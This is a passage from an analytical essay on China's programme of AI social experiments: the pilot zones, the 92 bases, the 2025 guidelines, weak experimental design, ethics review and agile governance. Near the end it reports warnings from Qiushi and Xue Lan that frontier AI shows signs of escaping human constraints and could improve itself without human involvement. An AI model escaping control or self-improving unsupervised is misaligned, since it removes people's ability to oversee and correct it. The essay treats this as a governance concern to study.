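AI models may also change many times during a long experiment. Pane's team received its grant in 2007 and didn't publish its main results until 2014. Xu accepts that new technology can make an experiment's results obsolete. Su and Huang can reply that they are looking for patterns in how society changes, which should outlast any one product. For instance, teachers may need a year to adapt to many kinds of software. But if the software had improved greatly between the two years of the algebra trial, nobody could have told whether the teachers or the software had caused the better results.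 Researchers could reduce these problems by keeping some schools on the old version and publishing interim results, although Su doesn't propose this.

Faster research helps only if it is sound. A Nature Portfolio journal retracted a widely noticed paper by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University, 404 Media reported in *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. The paper had combined earlier studies and concluded that ChatGPT helps students learn. A ministry that had rewritten its rules for schools because of that paper would have been misled even though it was following the evidence.

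### Governing by experiment

Su wants officials to use the findings for evidence-based governance (循证治理), basing rules on systematic research and revising them as results come in. Experimentalist governance (实验主义治理), his cycle of action, review and adjustment, relies more on practice than on proof. In *智能社会研究*, he and his co-authors look to countless grassroots attempts to work out where the boundary between human and machine should lie. They expect ordinary people as well as elites to contribute, from China's Loess Plateau to the deserts of Africa.

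Xu, who studies the ethics of technology at Nanjing Agricultural University, draws on the scholars Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin to describe a more orderly version, in which a government sets broad goals and ways to measure success, then lets local bodies find their own methods. The government compares their results, makes adjustments and repeats the process. Xu regards AI social experiments as one form of this approach.

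The two kinds of governance can conflict, because constant adjustment spoils the comparisons that good evidence depends on. One solution is to leave an arrangement unchanged for a year and compare the results before changing it.

Self-driving cars suit the experimentalist approach well. According to Xu, China has 17 national test zones and has opened more than 35,000 kilometres of road for testing. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two models that can drive themselves under certain conditions, but only on specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing and within speed limits. Regulators can extend such permissions step by step, because crashes are easy to notice and investigators can usually find the cause. A slow change in what people believe is much harder to notice, and a government might miss it through several rounds of review.

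Su and his co-authors call experimentalist governance the only feasible approach because they expect the older methods to fail. Xu also argues from the faults of the alternatives. He considers law too rigid for AI and thinks safeguards built into the design of systems can't keep up with innovation. He argues that governance by risk category copes badly with general-purpose AI and with harms that appear only years later. Such delayed harms are a problem for experiments too.

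Su is wrong to claim that experimentalist governance is the only way to handle AI's effects. A government can also make developers prove that a system is safe before they sell it, as it does with medicines, or ban a use outright. Experiments themselves need someone with the power to set limits and stop them, which is command and control. Experimentalist governance is a good way to handle effects that appear quickly and people can reverse.

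Xu proposes several safeguards. Before an experiment starts, experts should assess the risks, and there should be limits and forbidden areas for each sector and a plan for each level of risk. High-risk uses should start small and expand only once the risks are under control, and a serious warning should end the trial. Participants should give informed consent and be free to leave at any time without giving a reason. An outside body should check how well the experiment protected their rights, and its findings should shape the next round.

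Xu's most contentious proposal is to excuse companies from some liability so that they are willing to take part. In a technical test, a company that kept to its registered plan and stayed within the risk limits would not be liable for unexpected faults. Once a system is in wider use, the exemption would cover only minor harm from the technology's inherent limits, not deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence. To qualify, a company would have to register the risks in advance, carry out its safety plan, report regularly to the government and accept outside supervision.

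These conditions matter because Xu wants companies to lead the experiments but admits that companies may hide risks and that some participants may manipulate data. An exemption also leaves someone else to bear the harm. Xu would give injured participants access to complaints procedures, courts and mediation, but these are of limited use against a company the law has already excused. A compensation fund, paid for by the companies that run the experiments, would protect participants better.

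## The national programme: what was done, what it showed and its ethics

AI social experiments entered national policy in August 2019, as one of four tasks for the cities that hosted the Ministry of Science and Technology's AI pilot zones. Under the ministry's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019), these cities had to run long-term experiments across several disciplines and keep objective records of how AI affects behaviour, incomes and the structure of employment. Their other three tasks were to demonstrate AI technology, try out policies and build infrastructure, all of which put more AI into use.

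The ministry wanted about 20 zones by 2023 and chose cities that were already strong in AI. In principle, a city needed a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan (about US$700 million), good universities, data centres and special funds for AI. These conditions are sensible for an industrial policy but produce an unrepresentative sample, because jobs may change quite differently in a farming county. Each city also had to report to the ministry every December and propose practices for others to copy, which gave it a reason to report successes.

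The Ministry of Science and Technology (2020) revised the guidelines in September 2020. An excerpt in the *Smart Education Newsletter*, apparently from the revised text, no longer mentions jobs or incomes in its passage on social experiments. Cities were now to observe AI's effects on individuals, organisations and society. This requirement is broader but easier to satisfy, because a city can meet it without counting job losses.

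### The 92 bases and the plan of December 2021

In September 2021 the CAC, the national planning agency, the education ministry and other departments named 92 experiment bases. Ten are comprehensive and 82 specialise in a field such as education. According to Tong Lili in the *Smart Education Newsletter*, the bases are meant to find out how an intelligent society works and to create models of good governance that speed up the building of a digital society. It is hard for one base to do both, because officials who have promised a model for the country will be reluctant to report that it failed.

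Three months later the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body in charge of internet policy, put the experiments into the national informatisation plan for 2021 to 2025. The plan covers medicine, city management, elderly care, the environment, education, and accident and disaster prevention. In medicine, for example, researchers are to study how well AI works in diagnosis and drug development, how it affects staff and patients, and whether its use in disease control threatens privacy.

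In elderly care, the plan calls for research on the correlation between AI and old people's happiness. Such a correlation could exist even if AI had no effect. For example, pensioners with care robots may be happier than those without because they are richer or have more attentive children.

The project on accidents and disasters is barely an experiment. It combines AI with satellites, video surveillance, networked sensors and emergency broadcasts to detect dangers earlier and save lives. This may be well worth doing, but the plan includes no research question about how people react to the extra surveillance. The project is an example of what *Key Ideas and Practical Approaches of Intelligent Social Governance*, an article in a journal of Central China Normal University, calls "social governance by means of intelligence", rather than the governance of an intelligent society that Su wants.

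### The 2025 guidelines

The fullest official account of how to run an AI social experiment is *智能社会发展与治理标准化指引（2025版）*, a set of guidelines for developing standards for an intelligent society. The CAC and the State Administration for Market Regulation released it on 10 June 2025, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The guidelines are a voluntary reference for local governments, universities and companies.

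The guidelines divide AI's effects into three levels:

| Level | Examples of AI in use | Effects to look for | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro: individuals | Self-driving cars, smart homes, customer service | Changes in state of mind, behaviour, values and relationships | App use and movements; surveys of perceived risk, happiness and security |
| Middle: organisations and industries | Education, healthcare, finance | Changes in workflow, duties and relations within organisations | Sales, productivity and quality; speed of response; cooperation within an industry |
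| Macro: society | Digital government, smart cities, emergency management | Changes in governance, public services and public participation | Speed of government response; growth and energy saving; fairness of services and satisfaction with them |

At the micro level, researchers studying face recognition might ask residents whether they feel safer, and those studying online games might look at addiction, overspending and family relationships. The macro-level measures are less satisfactory. The guidelines list public opinion and public participation among the things AI may change, but the suggested measures mostly concern efficient government, economic growth and good services. A city could take all these measurements without learning whether AI had changed its residents' beliefs, and such a change is one of Su's main fears.

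An experiment involves three parties: one that uses the AI system, one that studies it and one that supplies the technology. They choose a setting and design the experiment together. The researchers then choose something they can measure for each broad effect, such as changes in how people travel. They draw a sample, set up an experimental group and a comparison group, and collect data through observation, surveys and digital records. Finally, the parties use the results to write technical standards and policy advice.

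The comparison group is an advance on the 2019 guidelines, but one example in the new guidelines undermines it. In that example, researchers judge a recommendation algorithm by analysing online sales before and after its introduction. If a shop installs the algorithm in October, they could easily mistake the November rise from China's Singles' Day sales for the effect of the algorithm.

The guidelines don't require researchers to assign people or places at random, announce in advance what they will measure, or publish the results. Evaluators judge a finished experiment partly on how well the parties built the setting, managed risks, kept to the plan and put the findings to use. An experiment that found no effect could score poorly on the use of its findings, even though a government about to spend money on the system would very much need to know that it had no effect.

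### How much of the policy was Su's?

Neither the 2019 nor the 2025 guidelines name Su or Tsinghua. In their December 2019 article, reprinted in the *Smart Education Newsletter*, Su and Huang Cui wrote that the CAC and other ministries had drawn up an action plan for nationwide experiments. If so, the national programme was under way almost two years before the CAC named the bases.

Guo Xunhua of Tsinghua told the UN's Internet Governance Forum in June 2025 that the institute's work had attracted strong government attention, according to Digital Watch. He credited the CAC and the market regulator with organising the 2025 guidelines and mentioned research by Tsinghua and the China National Institute of Standardization in the same passage, so Tsinghua may have helped to draft them.

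The scholars' claim to have prompted the policy has some support from outside Tsinghua. Yu Xue and Li Lun (2023), two ethicists at Dalian University of Technology, write in 人工智能社会实验的伦理关切 ("Ethical Concerns on Social Experiments of Artificial Intelligence") that Chinese scholars were the first to propose the concept, in 2019. Nankai University identified Su as leader of the programme's expert group in 2020. The 2025 guidelines also use his language, including "intelligent society" and the idea of basing governance on scientific evidence. They don't name him, but this is weak evidence against his influence because Chinese ministries seldom credit individual scholars in such documents. Su very probably supplied much of the method and vocabulary, but the documents don't show whether the ministries would have done something similar without him.

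### Counts and stories

At the same forum, Su said that the programme had over 2,000 application scenarios (settings where people use AI, such as a hospital's X-ray department) and about 30,000 participants. These figures measure the amount of activity, not AI's effects on people.

These figures also imply an average of only about 15 participants per scenario (30,000 / 2,000). If the participants are the people under study, most scenarios are too small to be useful experiments on their own. With 15 people split into two groups, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. The algebra course that John Pane's team tested in American high schools raised scores by about 0.2 standard deviations. To detect an effect that small, researchers need nearly 400 people in each group, and more if they assign whole schools. If the 30,000 are instead the officials,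 engineers and researchers who run the scenarios, the figures don't show how many people the programme has studied.

Researchers could learn much more from the scenarios by combining them. For example, fifty schools that try the same AI tutor could form one reasonably good experiment if they measure the same things and have comparison schools. The standard measures in the 2025 guidelines would help.

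Su's book with Zhou Chaolan of Range came out of a first round of research in cities such as Ordos, in Inner Mongolia. Its ten stories cover subjects including fairer education in remote mountain areas, industrial safety, social governance and public health. According to Digital Watch, Su told the forum that the stories are valuable because ordinary people at the grassroots created them. Stories like these can reveal uses and obstacles that planners didn't anticipate, but ten chosen from over 2,000 scenarios can't show how often AI helps, or how much. Su said that Springer would publish the book in 2026, though it is unclear whether it has.

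Dou Guimei, who heads Tsinghua University Primary School and co-directs Tsinghua's experiment base, described one project at the forum. Her school uses data platforms, solar power and a smart sports field to monitor the environment and manage resources, and it uses AI to help plan lessons. It has also sent a proposal for low-carbon campuses to more than 10,000 students worldwide. Comparing the school's electricity bills with those of similar schools would better test whether the technology saves energy.

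The frankest speaker was Ahmed Elsabbagh, an engineering professor at Ain Shams University in Egypt, who was not part of the programme. He said that students were "very smart" at using AI to cheat and that academics had problems when they used it to write proposals. A programme designed to find AI's effects early should produce many such reports.

The research associated with Su includes more than counts and anecdotes, but AgentSociety simulates people in software, and Tong's app test had no comparison group. One careful experiment with real people and a comparison group would strengthen Su's case more than many more scenarios would.

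### Privacy, deception and dirty hands

Experiments on real people raise ethical problems that simulations mostly avoid. Yu Xue and Li Lun see the appeal of introducing AI into part of society and watching closely, since its risks are hard to predict. But they point out that experiments meant to solve the ethical problems of AI create ethical problems of their own, which they call a second-order problem. They name privacy, deception and "dirty hands", a philosophers' term for doing wrong for the sake of a greater good.

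A city that tests face recognition at the gates of housing estates could face all three. Researchers would need to record who comes and goes. Residents might change their behaviour if they knew what the researchers were studying, so the researchers would be tempted not to tell them. And if officials already suspected that the system misidentified some groups more than others, they would be knowingly exposing those people to a risk of harm so that the rest of the country could learn from it.

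Yu Xue and Li Lun propose that researchers follow four principles from the medical ethics of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect people's autonomy, do good, avoid harm and treat people justly. They also say researchers should submit their plans to a full ethics review and keep the risks as low as possible.

The principles are a good start, but they fit medicine better than housing estates. A patient can refuse a new drug without affecting anyone else, but a resident can't refuse a camera at the only gate. The city would have to offer another way in, such as a key card, or get the consent of the residents as a group, which still overrides those who object. The principles can also conflict. Deceiving residents may produce knowledge that protects millions of people, but it doesn't respect the residents' autonomy. The researcher wants the data, so someone else should decide which principle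 takes priority.

### Who answers for a failed experiment

Yu Ding and Li Zhengfeng (2024), in 智能社会实验:场景创新的责任鸿沟与治理 ("Intelligence Social Experiments"), raise a different problem, that it may be impossible to hold anyone properly responsible when an AI system causes harm. Li works at Tsinghua, so this criticism comes partly from Su's own university. Yu and Li distinguish four such "responsibility gaps", which a hospital's trial of an AI system for reading brain scans can illustrate.

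Suppose the system misses a stroke and the patient dies. Perhaps nobody was negligent enough to deserve blame or punishment, which is a gap in culpability. The doctor may be unable to explain to the family why the system failed, which is a gap in moral accountability, and the hospital may be unable to explain it to the public, which is a gap in public accountability. Before the accident, the engineers, doctors and officials may each have assumed that preventing such errors was someone else's job, which Yu Ding and Li Zhengfeng call a gap in active responsibility.

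Their remedy is "meaningful human control", an idea also used in debates about autonomous weapons. The person formally in charge must understand the system and be able to step in, so that responsibility rests with someone who really has control. A doctor who approves 200 scans an hour on the system's advice, for example, is unlikely to meet this standard.

Researchers could test a doctor's control by mixing old scans with known errors into the day's work and counting how many errors the doctor catches. The result would help any hospital thinking of buying the system. But the test works best if the doctor doesn't know which scans are old, so it involves some of the deception that worries Yu Xue and Li Lun. Asking doctors beforehand to agree to occasional hidden tests would remove most of the objection.

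The 2025 guidelines contain the nearest thing to an official reply. Anyone running an AI social experiment must tell users what the technology does and what its limits are, and respect their right to consent. Users should be able to leave easily, and people who can't use the technology should have an alternative. Researchers must consider vulnerable groups when they draw samples. The guidelines also call for emergency plans, "necessary" ethics review, traceable responsibility and a way to hold people to account for accidents.

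The guidelines cover much of what the critics asked for, but their consent rules are written for users. Pupils in a comparison school don't use the AI tutor, yet researchers still collect their marks and perhaps much else. The guidelines also don't specify who should carry out the ethics review or compensate people who are harmed.

Tong wanted independent third parties to organise experiments in education, and participants to know that they are taking part. But in her scheme education authorities oversee everything from the aims to the use of the results, which leaves little room for independence. More reviewers may soon be available, since a vice-minister of industry said in August 2026 that several cities were being organised to carry out AI ethics reviews, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). An experiment would be safer with reviewers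 from a different city, who have no stake in its success.

### Fast rules and slow experiments

Su's programme is one of several Chinese responses to the problem that AI changes faster than governments can write rules. The best known is "agile governance", which Xue Lan, Su's colleague at Tsinghua's public policy school, helped to develop. Xue chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. The science ministry consulted members of this committee and one other body when it assessed cities' plans for pilot zones.

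Regulators usually study a problem thoroughly, consult widely and then issue comprehensive rules. Xue told Kuo in *Agile Governance* that AI has already changed by the time they finish. He wants them to act quickly and accept that their rules will be incomplete and sometimes wrong. He also wants regulators and companies to stop treating each other as enemies, because neither side fully understands the technology and each knows things the other doesn't.

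A government can combine agile governance, which is fast, with Su's deliberately slow experiments by issuing a provisional rule quickly and then using experiments to decide whether to keep it. Experiments would also give regulators evidence that doesn't come from the companies they regulate, as long as those companies don't run the experiments.

The government's latest plans allow for this. China still has no single national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, promised to speed up work on a comprehensive one. He also promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026). The government will review its rules periodically and change those that no longer fit.

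Experiments could supply the evidence those reviews will need. Wang wants, for example, to prevent addiction to AI and emotional dependence on it. Suppose regulators are considering a rule that chatbots must suggest a break after an hour. They could first try it on a randomly chosen half of a large group of adult volunteers, then compare how long the two halves spend with the chatbot and how lonely they feel six months later. If there is no difference, regulators can drop the idea before imposing it on everyone.

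Wang also promised to monitor job losses. Monitoring can show that a city has lost 10,000 clerical jobs, but not how many of those losses AI caused. Comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times would give a better estimate.

The planning agency has its own method of trial, the regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under supervision with more room for error. Wang said sandboxes would have rules for entry, testing, use and exit, and plans for absorbing risks. A sandbox mainly shows whether a company can run its product acceptably. It becomes a social experiment if researchers also compare the product's users with similar people who don't use it.

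Experiments are much less useful against the danger that most worries some of China's leading voices, which is that AI could escape human control. On 16 November 2026 the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay on global AI governance by Qing Yuan (2026), 如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战. Qing Yuan warned that frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival.

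Xue had made a similar point in July. He divided AI's risks into misuse, loss of control and systemic effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning, according to Pekingnology (2026). He said people must prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, because nobody could know how capable it might become. Su's experiments are suited mainly to studying the systemic effects. Xue thinks these are only starting to appear because society has not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale, which supports Su's case for studying them now.

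Qing Yuan recommends leaving industry reasonable room for trials while setting red lines. For many social harms, experiments can help decide where those lines should be. A city can find out how many hours of chatbot use make teenagers lonelier and set a limit accordingly. But governments have to set the limit for a self-improving AI system in advance, because nobody can safely find it by trial.

A company can also refuse to take part in an experiment, and only binding rules can force it to report accidents, withdraw a dangerous product or pay its victims. A comprehensive AI law could improve the experiments too, by requiring their organisers to publish every result and compensate anyone they harm.
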